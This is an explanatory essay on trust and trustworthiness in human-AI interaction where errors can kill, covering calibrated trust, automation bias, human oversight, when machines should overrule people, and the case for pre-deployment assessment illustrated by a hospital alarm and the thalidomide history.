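# Trustworthiness in human-AI interaction when errors can injure or kill

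## What trustworthiness means when an error can injure or kill

Trustworthiness is the property that makes trust in a person, a machine or a combination of the two warranted. Wherever people work with artificial intelligence (AI), they face the question of who or what deserves trust. The question is most pressing in *existentially consequential* interactions, those in which an error can injure, sicken or kill someone. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have studied such interactions for decades, though rarely under that name, and much of what they know comes from machines without AI, such as autopilots and industrial controllers.

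"Existential" refers here to the existence of individual people. In debates about AI, the word more often appears in "existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. If a heart monitor fails to sound an alarm when it should, the patient may die, though humanity as a whole is not at risk.

The term "existentially consequential" covers only some high-stakes interactions. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses credit scoring to illustrate the risk people take when they depend on AI. A wrong score can leave a lender with a default or deny an applicant a loan they deserved. Those losses can be severe, but a bank can correct a score and pay compensation. The nearest established term is "safety-critical", which *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023)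 applies to industries where a failure may kill or seriously injure people, or harm the environment, plant or property. "Existentially consequential" covers fewer kinds of harm but applies in more settings, because it describes a single interaction, including one where a person is using a phone alone at home.

A radiologist may read a scan with software that marks suspected tumours, and may miss a cancer if the software fails to mark it. Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, gives the example of a car that recognises pedestrians in ordinary weather but may fail to do so in heavy rain. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe pilots who trusted their Airbus A320's autopilot so much that they did not take manual control before the plane crashed. A combat identification aid tells a soldier whether the figure ahead is friend or foe,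 and a wrong answer can lead the soldier to shoot a comrade. A chatbot produces only text, but someone with chest pain who reads that it is probably heartburn may stay at home. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2026), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that talking to a chatbot feels safe even though it is risky.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An alarm system on a hospital ward at night can show how these ideas differ. Software reads each patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level, rates the risk that the patient is about to deteriorate, and sounds an alarm on the nurse's handset when the rating passes a threshold. The nurse goes to the bed, examines the patient, and either calls a doctor or silences the alarm. The definitions are the same whether the rating comes from a model trained on thousands of patient records or from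 a simple table of points.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system outputs or does. Lee and See distinguish the two because trust alone doesn't determine reliance. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if time and workload allow. A nurse may trust an alarm completely but not respond because she is resuscitating someone else, or distrust it but respond every time because the hospital's rules require her to.

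The other widely used definition comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party. This makes trust an intention, which is one step closer to action than an attitude. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the two definitions are compatible. In their account, a person weighs how trustworthy the system seems against the risk of doing without it, and this produces the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe. Lee and See's definition is more useful for safety because it separates what the nurse thinks of the alarm from what she does when it sounds, and either can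 be wrong when the other is right.

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that a party's trustworthiness depends on its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Predictability alone is not enough to earn trust. When a boss predictably punishes people who bring bad news, employees keep bad news to themselves because they know what the boss will do.

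All this largely applies to the nurse. For machines, Lee and See substitute performance (how well the automation has worked), process (whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have goodwill or keep a commitment, and so whether it can be trustworthy in the full sense or merely reliable. The safety question can start from a more modest definition by Jacovi and colleagues, who call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract", an explicit statement of what it is supposed to do, if it is capable of keeping that contract. For the ward alarm, the contract might be to sound early enough for a doctor to help whenever an adult patient on this ward begins to deteriorate.

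The words "adult" and "this ward" matter. A model can classify medical samples well when they resemble its training data and badly when they have unusual features, even though the wording of the contract is the same. A system's *operating conditions* are the setting, users, cases and limits for which someone has assessed it. Evidence that the alarm works for adults after surgery does not show that it works for children, or in a ward with half the staff.

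### Warranted and unwarranted trust

Mayer and colleagues' three factors describe how the other party appears to the person deciding whether to trust. Appearances can be wrong, so a person may trust or distrust a system whether or not it is trustworthy, which gives four cases. Jacovi and colleagues sort these cases by cause. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and distrust warranted if the system's incapacity causes it.

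| | The cause is how well the alarm works | The cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | *Warranted trust.* The nurse responds at once because she has seen the alarm find deteriorating patients. | *Unwarranted trust.* She responds at once because the screen looks modern and precise. |
| **Distrust** | *Warranted distrust.* She disregards the pulse reading for patients with an irregular heartbeat because the software misreads it. | *Unwarranted distrust.* She disregards the alarm because of gossip about a different product. |

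Under the causal definition, trust can be tested, at least in principle, by changing how well the system works and seeing whether the trust changes too. A nurse whose confidence rests on the screen will feel as confident after a faulty software update as before it. Even trust in a good system can therefore be unwarranted. Nothing goes wrong while the system stays good, but the nurse has no protection if it gets worse. The danger is real. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

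Lee and See ask a slightly different question, whether the amount of trust matches the system's capabilities. They call trust *calibrated* when it does. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse, the rejection of automation that would have helped. They use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of capability, so by their definition distrust is always a mistake. In Jacovi and colleagues' sense, however, a nurse who rightly disregards a faulty reading is distrustful and correct. Calibration also has to account for specific functions and conditions. A nurse whose overall opinion of the alarm is fair can still go wrong if she does not know which functions are weak, or that it works less well when a sensor is loose.

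Wisniewski and colleagues object that matching trust to capability is not enough, because whether the nurse should use the alarm also depends on how patients would fare without it. She could judge the alarm accurately and still be wrong to defer to it, because she underrates her own skill. This is a fair point, and the definition of *overreliance* includes it: acting on a system's output when it is wrong and one could have done better without it. If nobody could have spotted the error, the fault lies with the system, and telling the nurse to be more sceptical would not have saved the patient.

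These distinctions blur when researchers measure them. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a typical experiment varies how trustworthy a tool is and records how much people rely on it, and researchers have used how often users follow the AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. Such an experiment can show whether people act on wrong advice, but it is less able to show why. The reason matters because a nurse who follows wrong advice out of confidence in the tool needs a different remedy from one who follows it because of a rule.

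### Why the unit is the joint system

An alarm may stay silent while a patient gets worse, because a sensor has slipped or because the illness doesn't show in the pulse and breathing until late. The nurse can still catch the failure if she notices on her round that the patient is grey and confused. When the alarm sounds for a patient who is well, she can check, find the loose sensor and put it back. The nurse fails in different ways, such as being busy at the far end of the ward or mistaking a drowsy patient for a sleeping one. An alarm then brings her to the bed, and if she doesn't answer, the hospital can have it ring a doctor instead.

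Each of these protections depends on the other party's habits. The nurse catches a silent failure because she still makes rounds. If she starts to take silence as a sign that all is well and makes fewer rounds, she may miss a patient she would have found before the hospital bought the alarm. If the alarm sounds too often for healthy patients, she may start to silence it without looking, even when it is correct. A fairly accurate alarm could therefore make the ward safer, leave it about as safe as before, or make it more dangerous, and testing the software alone can't show which. An assessment has to cover the *joint system*, which is the AI, the people who work with it and their procedures, taken together.

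Having a person check an AI also helps less than one might expect if both rely on the same information. A nurse who judges patients only from the readings that feed the alarm will tend to miss the same patients the alarm misses. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report, draws on research showing that calibrated trust makes no difference when the performance of person and automation is highly correlated. Knowing when to defer to the alarm doesn't help a nurse who has no better judgment to use instead. The same report notes that it can be sensible to rely on an AI that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. That benefit is visible only when one considers the ward as a whole.

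Kshirsagar makes a similar argument about the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which she attributes to a wider problem of automation, human judgment and trust, and not simply to failed software or hardware. The joint-system view makes testing harder, though. Bach and colleagues observe that the quality of an interaction can vary between users and places even when the AI is identical, so a manufacturer cannot test its product once and assume the result holds in every hospital. They also found little direct evidence. Of 481 search results for 2011 to April 2023, they kept 13 studies that examined a concrete AI system in a safety-critical industry with its intended users. Their criteria were strict and they searched only two databases, so more research exists than they counted, but the small number still suggests that developers and researchers had often studied the machine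 without the people who use it.

One way a joint system goes wrong is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when the nurse sees a low risk rating and does not examine the patient. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the concern to early research on computer decision aids, whose users tended to follow advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant.

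*Loss of vigilance* is the fading of attention in someone who watches for a failure that rarely happens. Good performance can contribute to it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe work by Knee and Schryver, who traced misplaced trust partly to machines that perform consistently well at tasks their operators do not fully understand. The evidence does not clearly show that trusting personalities are to blame. In an experiment that Lee and See report, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. This single result does not prove that trusting people watch more carefully, but it counts against the idea that a hospital could solve the problem by hiring sceptics.

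*Deskilling*, the loss of a person's unaided ability through regular use of an aid, happens more slowly. A nurse who has worked with the alarm for ten years may recognise a deteriorating patient less readily than she once did, and a newly qualified colleague may never have learned to. This would weaken the joint system even if the software never changed, and a trial lasting a few weeks would probably not detect it.

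### What life-threatening stakes change

In ordinary work, people learn how far to trust a tool by using it. Lee and See describe a field study by Zuboff in which operators' trust in new technology rested first on trial and error, then on understanding, and finally on something like faith. This is a reasonable way to learn to use a spreadsheet, but a nurse who learns this way on a hospital ward may discover a tool's limits only after an error has killed a patient.

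Jacovi and colleagues point out that the cases that arise in real use are the most realistic guide to a model's behaviour, and that test sets only approximate them. The best evidence therefore arrives after people are already at risk. *Pre-deployment assessment*, the gathering and judging of safety evidence before people are exposed to a capability, has to rely on weaker evidence. In industries such as nuclear power, it usually produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

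The person who may die is often not the person who decided to trust the system. Definitions of trust assume someone who accepts a risk in the hope of a benefit. The nurse fits this only in part, since she may be risking her job but not her life. The patient may be unconscious and unaware that the alarm exists. A pedestrian has no say in the software of an approaching car. The National Academies discuss research on such passive and incidental users, who encounter a technology because of other people's choices. Even if the nurse's trust were perfectly calibrated, the arrangement would not be acceptable if the alarm were badly suited to her patients. Someone must be able to justify the risk to the people who could not refuse it.

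Bach and colleagues note that quick, intuitive judgment serves experienced people well in simple, familiar situations, but that slow deliberation guards better against bias in other situations. A pilot near the ground or a driver at speed may face an unfamiliar situation and have no time to deliberate. A person who cannot check the machine's output before acting on it is not a safeguard against its errors, even if the procedure manual assigns them that role, so the checking has to happen beforehand.

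Refusing to trust the machine is also unsafe. Mehrotra and colleagues report that investigators of accidents, including a train accident near Baltimore, found that operators' lack of trust in information from their control systems contributed to the accidents. A nurse who confirms every reading by hand before calling for help will catch some false alarms, but she will also lose minutes when a patient's heart has stopped.

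## Whether a machine can be trustworthy, and what is asked of its human partner

Suppose a patient bleeds internally one night after an operation and the ward alarm stays silent. She takes a beta-blocker, a drug that holds the pulse down, so her heart does not race as a bleeding patient's usually does, and the software keeps rating her risk as low. Nobody comes to her bed, and she dies before morning. Her family will ask who let her down, and philosophers disagree about whether the alarm itself could have. This matters in practice because each account of a trustworthy machine implies a different view of what counts as a failure.

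### Four accounts of a trustworthy machine

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. People are annoyed when a shelf they rely on gives way, but they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, because they had counted on the friend's goodwill. In 2020 Mark Ryan used a similar distinction to argue that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it has no feelings towards the people who depend on it and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He also feared that calling AI trustworthy would shift responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. On this view the alarm did not wrong the patient, but the manufacturer may have, if it never checked how the software handles patients on beta-blockers. The hospital that bought the product, or a nurse who skipped a round, may also have wronged the patient.

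Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, objects that Ryan applies expectations from human relationships to a very different setting without showing that they belong there. This seems right, though it doesn't resolve the worry about responsibility. For safety, the bigger limitation is that a hospital can't use goodwill to tell a good alarm from a bad one, because no alarm has goodwill. Everything the hospital needs to find out is then a matter of reliability.

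Jacovi and Miller drop the requirement of goodwill. If a trustworthy model is one that can keep its contract, then whether the alarm failed the patient depends on the contract's wording. If the contract was to sound whenever an adult on this ward began to deteriorate, the alarm broke it. If the manufacturer had excluded patients on beta-blockers, the alarm kept its contract, and the hospital was at fault for depending on it in her case. But no alarm catches every deteriorating patient, so an honest contract would state a rate, such as catching 90 in every 100. The patient may then be one of the ten the alarm was expected to miss. No single death can break such a contract, though a run of deaths could show that the alarm never met it. Jacovi and Miller chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation, so it does at least identify someone who must answer.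 However, the patient never agreed to the terms, and Ferrario notes that designers typically select them.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp instead argue that an AI is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function, and that it needs no motives to do so. The ward alarm's function is to warn of deterioration, so on this account its silence was a failure even if the small print excluded patients on beta-blockers. This stops a manufacturer from escaping blame by writing a narrow contract. But the function itself can be hard to settle. A hospital may have bought the alarm so that fewer nurses could cover more beds, and the alarm could serve that purpose well even while patients died.

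Ferrario largely accepts the contract view of trustworthiness and asks when someone is justified in believing that a system is trustworthy. He treats trustworthiness as a combination of properties, such as accuracy and security, that change over time and whose true levels nobody knows exactly. Designers estimate these levels before release, but the estimates can go out of date, for example when doctors start to prescribe a new drug. A nurse who is 90% confident that the alarm deserves trust holds what philosophers call a *credence*, a belief with a degree of confidence. Her credence is vindicated if the real probability is also 90%. It is justified if she reached it through an assessment process that usually produces vindicated credences, and not, say, from the look of the screen.

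She cannot run thousands of tests at the bedside, so Ferrario expects users to rely on certificates from auditors and regulators. After the patient's death, his account focuses on the people who vouched for the alarm and how they reached their judgment. They could be at fault even if the alarm had met the terms of its contract.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to when the aim is to keep patients alive. A contract or a function determines what someone has to show about the alarm, and Ferrario's account sets a standard for showing it. Under all of them, the family can hold only people accountable, which is the part of Ryan's argument most worth keeping.

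### What reliability leaves out

A high success rate doesn't settle whether a hospital should trust a machine, because the machine may be reliable at the wrong task. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use words about trust to judge whether someone is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. With machines, people care mostly about reliability and capability. Wood gives the example of a weapon-targeting system that finds and hits enemy vehicles almost every time but never takes account of civilians nearby. A system with safeguards would strike less reliably but be more ethical. Similarly, a hospital alarm may predict transfers to intensive care very well but give no warning for patients who die without being transferred.

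A success rate also doesn't show which cases a system gets wrong. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If people discover that it is usually right about one kind of case, they can start using it for those cases, although its overall score has not changed. Two ward alarms might each miss ten deteriorating patients in a hundred. Nurses who know that one alarm misses mainly patients on beta-blockers can examine those patients every hour, but if nobody knows why the other alarm fails, nurses have no reason to check any patient more often than the rest.

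Unfamiliar cases make this worse, because machines can fail where a person would not expect difficulty. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for anyone to notice, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with near-total confidence. When a doctor confuses two similar illnesses, colleagues can anticipate the mistake because they might make it themselves. A nurse working with alarm software may double-check the patients she finds puzzling and miss the software's error on one she considers straightforward.

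A system can also pass its tests for reasons that will not hold in use. According to Jacovi and Miller, testers who apply test results to real use must assume that the data represent the cases and outcomes that matter, that those cases will not change much over time, and that the score measures whether the system keeps its contract. These assumptions can appear to hold when they do not. Nurses, for instance, take readings more often from patients who worry them. An alarm trained on old records could learn that frequent readings precede deterioration, and so score well by tracking the nurses' suspicions. If the hospital then fitted every patient with a sensor that takes readings at fixed intervals, the alarm would lose that clue and much of its accuracy.

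Inspecting how the model reaches its ratings might expose such a shortcut. Jacovi and Miller call trust based on such inspection *intrinsic*, and trust based on test results or a track record *extrinsic*. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's actual reasoning and to know roughly what good reasoning looks like, so even a simple model may not help a layperson. Wood doubts that explanations will solve the problem, because they can be as opaque as the system they describe, and users who catch a misleading one may lose more trust than if they had received none. He adds that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. That comparison has limits, because a nurse's colleagues had much the same training and can guess what she might overlook.

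### What the human partner needs

The usual answer to these weaknesses is to put a person in charge. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) lists human oversight among the requirements in the European Union's AI Act that are meant to make AI worthy of public trust. Whether oversight makes anyone safer depends on the person and on the job the hospital gives her.

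First, the nurse must be able to do the task without the aid. If she can recognise internal bleeding from cold skin and a restless manner, she has grounds for disagreeing with a low rating. She must also be paying attention, which is hard at four in the morning with thirty patients and a handset that has been quiet all night. Finally, she needs time to examine the patient and reach a view while treatment can still help.

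Authority to refuse has to exist in practice as well as on paper. If the hospital asks for a written justification only when a nurse departs from the alarm's rating, following the rating is safest for her career. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka expects that people with the power to override an AI will seldom use it, because of psychological pressure and because overriding undoes the efficiency that led the organisation to adopt the AI. She cites COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers did not intend courts to use it alone, but she writes that in practice it has frequently become a stand-alone tool.

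The person must also be accountable, since someone who will never have to explain a decision has less reason to take care over it. But accountability without the other conditions does harm. Susienka quotes a 2019 report for the Council of Europe in which Karen Yeung warns that human overseers may become "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. They take the blame for a system they only partly control. A nurse in that position shields the manufacturer and the hospital from blame but does little to protect the patient.

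Shortfalls in these conditions multiply. Suppose the alarm fails to sound for ten patients who need it. If the nurse notices eight of them, reaches half of those in time, and feels able to insist on a doctor for half of the ones she reaches, she saves two. These numbers are invented, and experiments on overreliance suggest that many people would notice fewer than eight. Even with a fairly observant nurse, the hospital would get a fifth of the protection it might claim by saying that a person checks every rating.

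### Humans as handlers

Wood, writing mainly about military AI, argues that people preparing to work with opaque and partly autonomous systems should see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, rather than as users of a tool. Others have compared such systems to child soldiers, or to centaurs in which human and machine fuse. Wood thinks the comparison with children overstates how unpredictable an acceptable military system could be, and that the comparison with centaurs obscures the fact that a machine can do things its human partner never intended. He thinks a dog is a closer match because it is trainable and mostly reliable, but nobody can see into its mind and it sometimes disobeys.

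In Wood's view, familiarity with the AI makes a good handler. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Handlers should therefore take part in the AI's development during its training, learning what data it is trained on, watching it make mistakes, and trying to trick or break it. When the system is in use, they decide whether conditions are suitable, halt it if they are not, and answer for the outcome. Afterwards they help to find faults and have a say in retraining. In a hospital that followed this advice, some of the nurses would run a new alarm alongside their normal practice before relying on it, and test it on their most difficult past cases to find out what it misses.

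Wood points out that the comparison with dogs does not hold for software faults, which can recur on every machine running the same code, while one frightened dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. Handlers can also become too attached to a robot. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot.

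The least convincing part of Wood's proposal is his expectation that handlers who know a system well will have a gut feeling when it is about to go wrong. A nervous dog shows it in its posture, but an alarm that is about to miss a dying patient displays the same low rating it would for a healthy one. If such misses are rare, a nurse may work for years without seeing enough of them to develop an instinct. Wood calls his account a sketch, and it rests on analogy, with no measurements of how handlers perform. Its treatment of responsibility also depends on hospitals and armies accepting the whole proposal. If an organisation calls a nurse a handler but gives her no part in the training and no real power to halt the system, it has created another crumple zone.

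### When the machine should overrule the person

People fail too, and sometimes only the machine can act. Fighter pilots occasionally fly working aircraft into the ground, because a hard turn can drain blood from the brain until they faint, or because they are concentrating on a target and don't notice the nose dropping. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and hands control back. Its engineers gave it three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, later than an alert pilot would normally pull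 up.

Maggetti describes arrangements like this as the machine's side of a two-way relation of trust. In his sense, a system "trusts" its operator when it treats the operator's input as valid, and "distrusts" the operator when it questions or overrides that input. These terms don't imply that machines have feelings about people. He proposes assigning the final say according to which error would do more harm, so that a person decides when a false alarm would be catastrophic and the machine decides when a failure to act would be.

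Maggetti illustrates the rule with two incidents from Soviet history and imagines AI in each. In September 1983, a new early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report false because it showed so few missiles and no radar confirmed them. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite sensors. Maggetti argues that an AI with authority to retaliate would have followed its thresholds and launched. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators continued a test in unsafe conditions, and he imagines an AI that correctly warned them to shut down the reactor but could not do so itself. For decisions like Petrov's, he recommends confirmation from independent sources, a display of the system's uncertainty, and a guaranteed minimum time for people to think, which nobody can shorten on the spot. For reactors, he recommends automatic shutdowns that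 operators cannot disable alone.

These are thought experiments, and Maggetti wrote the AI's behaviour in both. He checked their plausibility by putting short questions to three chatbots, whose answers broadly agreed with him. Their agreement adds little, because chatbots learn from existing writing about the same two events. The real history of Chernobyl is better evidence. The plant already had non-AI machinery that could overrule its operators, and they had disabled two of its automatic shutdown circuits so that these would not interrupt the test.

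The rule should also consider how much harm an error does together with how often it happens. Ground-collision avoidance is a favourable case on both counts. An unnecessary pull-up usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climb, and the late trigger keeps such interventions rare, while failing to pull up when needed kills the pilot. The Boeing 737 MAX was a far less favourable case, because one faulty sensor could cause its automation to push the nose down. On a hospital ward, an alarm that rings a doctor after a nurse has silenced it overrules her, but its errors cause only an occasional wasted walk. A drug pump that refused to deliver a dose she had ordered would need much stronger evidence behind it, because both giving and withholding a drug can kill.

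### Why some decisions may need a human decider

So far, the best division of work has been the one that leaves the fewest people dead or injured. Susienka argues that certain decisions must also show respect for the people they affect, and that this would be true even if AI always reached the same conclusion as human experts. She builds on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. In her view, someone who faces life in prison, or who is refused cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who grasps what it will mean for their life, which she calls bearing the moral weight. An AI can make a recommendation, but she thinks it cannot take responsibility for applying it to a particular patient, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share the vulnerability of the people it affects.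 A doctor who merely reads out the recommendation does not bear the moral weight either.

She believes that people who hand over hard decisions may also lose the habit of questioning whether the rules they apply are good ones, and with it their sense of shared responsibility for their society.

Susienka limits her claim to decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as that between doctor and patient, and she treats time-critical cases like autonomous weapons and vehicles separately. Her argument therefore doesn't cover a silent alarm at four in the morning. It applies more naturally to a decision the next day about whether to stop treating a patient who is unlikely to recover.

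An obvious objection to Susienka's argument is that a victim's first interest is in not being harmed. If doctors wrongly gave up on five patients in a hundred and a machine on only one, reserving the decision for doctors would mean four more deaths. It is hard to imagine those four patients accepting this for the sake of being recognised. The objection does not refute her argument, which holds even when doctors and machines are equally accurate. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that people who have experienced biased treatment may prefer a machine. But the objection suggests that dignity should carry most weight when human and machine are about equally accurate, and less as the gap in accuracy grows.

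One of her supporting claims is weaker. She writes that we can learn nothing about an individual from statistics about similar people, so a patient deserves a judgment about their own case. But doctors also reason from similar patients, and a patient would be worse off if doctors stopped. A doctor can add knowledge that the records lack, such as what this patient said last week about how much more treatment she could bear. Often the patient could have both the machine's accuracy and a doctor who considers its recommendation, decides whether to endorse it, and explains the decision in person. Susienka doubts that such endorsements would mean much if doctors almost never disagreed with the machine. Her doubt would be justified wherever doctors lacked the time, skill or authority to disagree.

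### Whether trust is the right concept in an emergency

One could argue that trust is the wrong question in an emergency. An unconscious patient cannot trust anyone, and a nurse running to a bed has no time to consider whether she trusts the alarm she is answering. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* gives this some support, although its example is a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, but it has no trees for shelter, and she slips on wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was justified, but the length of the path was not what mattered most. The paper treats relying on advice as one of several strategies people can choose before a difficult moment arrives, along with adopting a fixed rule or routine and proceeding in small steps.

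Hospitals already prepare for emergencies in this way. If a nurse must go to the bed whenever the alarm sounds, her opinion of the alarm hardly matters at that moment, but it matters a good deal what the people who wrote the rule believed about the alarm and whether they had good grounds. The argument therefore holds for the nurse but not for the hospital, which had months to decide whether its patients would be safer with the alarm.

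Writers on emergency medicine have given these questions little attention. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, reviewed 33 publications and found that most discussed general concerns such as bias and privacy without considering what difference urgency and high stakes make. Nineteen were mostly positive about AI in emergency care, and none was negative overall. Lim and colleagues suggest that urgency might justify more flexible standards in some emergencies, while high stakes might call for stricter ones. These suggestions need not conflict, because they can apply at different times. A hospital can require strong evidence about the alarm before using it on the ward, and still excuse a nurse from discussing the alarm's rating with a patient whose heart has stopped.

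## Why assess before deployment, with or without AI

A hospital that wants strong evidence about an alarm before using it has to wait for the evidence and pay for it. It could instead install the alarm and see how patients fare. The argument against doing that has four steps:

1. Putting a new capability into use exposes people to a risk of death or permanent injury, which nobody can undo.
2. Many of those people have not agreed to the risk, and some are in no state to agree to anything.
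3. If the capability is dangerous, people will find out either by gathering evidence beforehand or by counting the dead, and learning from deaths is far more costly.
4. Whoever introduces the capability should therefore gather evidence first, and go ahead only if the evidence is good enough.

These steps apply with or without AI. They cover an alarm that runs on a trained model, one that adds up points from a table, and a new rota that gives each nurse eight patients at night instead of five. They apply much less to a music app, whose makers can try out new software on their customers because a failure is unlikely to injure anyone.

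The argument also assumes that evidence gathered before deployment can reveal the danger, and that waiting for this evidence does not cause more deaths than it prevents. Critics have challenged both assumptions, and the second is harder to defend.

### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have little experience of operating it. He argues that introducing such a technology into society is an experiment on the public, even if nobody calls it one. He doubts that informed consent, which medical researchers ask of each participant in a trial, can work as a safeguard for technology. The people at risk may be impossible to identify in advance, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however much others stood to gain. The information they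 would need may also not exist, because nobody yet knows the risks.

He proposes 16 conditions instead, derived from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. His first condition is that all other reasonable means of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests, be used before the public is involved. Some conditions stand in for individual consent. For example, a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and the people subject to it should know about it, have a say in how it runs and be able to withdraw. Others require that the experiment be monitored, that those running it be willing to stop it, and that any harm be either reversible or compensated.

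A hospital could meet some of these conditions by telling patients about the alarm on admission and offering hourly checks to anyone who would rather not depend on it. If a patient died, however, it could not meet the condition that harm be reversible, and compensation would go to her family. The conditions about learning first and containing the risk therefore matter more when the possible harm is death than they do for most technologies.

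Van de Poel thinks a new technology should be introduced gradually as well as studied beforehand, because testing will leave some surprises. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel treats his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, so a hospital can use his framework to decide what to consider but not how much evidence is enough.

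### Thalidomide and the rule for medicines

After the thalidomide disaster, medicine adopted a rule of proof before sale. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries recommended it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz asked the parents of malformed babies about the drug, and half reported using it. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, it had caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children by the time governments banned it.

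The United States largely escaped. Under the law of the time, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national regulator, did not block it within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, refused to approve thalidomide because the company had sent her too little safety data, much of it anecdotal. In October 1962 Congress changed the law. As FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains, a company now had to prove in well-controlled studies, whose subjects gave informed consent, that a drug worked, and it needed the agency's approval before selling the drug. A drug could therefore no longer reach the market just because the regulator had not acted.

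This protection had drawbacks. Tantibanchachai reports that FDA approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the decade after them. Critics also blamed the law for higher prices and for taking a personal choice away from patients. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, says the agency weighed the risk of approving unsafe drugs against the risk of delaying life-saving ones, then decided to emphasise evaluation before sale. We can't tell from the drop in approvals whether that was the right decision, since the missing drugs may have included both useless ones and ones that would have saved lives.

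The disaster also shows that tests can miss a danger. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* notes that the drug had appeared safe in animal tests. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, which is hostile to the 1962 law, points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so a company could have tested it on thousands of them without discovering the harm. This is a weak argument against testing in general but a good one against relying on the wrong test, because passing a test is evidence of safety only if a dangerous product would probably have failed it.

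In 1998 the FDA allowed a company to sell thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme that required doctors and patients to register. Patients who could become pregnant had to test negative before treatment, use two forms of contraception and take a pregnancy test every month. The same drug had caused the earlier disaster, but the operating conditions were now different because doctors knew who must not take it and the programme kept it away from those people.

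### What AI adds

Ordinary software can also kill, as it did in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the Boeing 737 MAX. Software therefore needs assessment before deployment with or without AI, but AI makes that assessment harder, partly because its failures are opaque. A doctor who reads a points table can see that it will underestimate the risk to patients on beta-blockers. With a trained model, the doctor may find this out only by testing it on such patients, and someone has to think of running that test.

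Testing is harder still for generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that such a system can respond differently to the same input, and that its makers often design it without a specific use in mind, so testers struggle to decide what to measure. They also cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI had considered how people interact with it. Most of the evidence at that time was therefore about the machine alone, not the joint system of person and AI.

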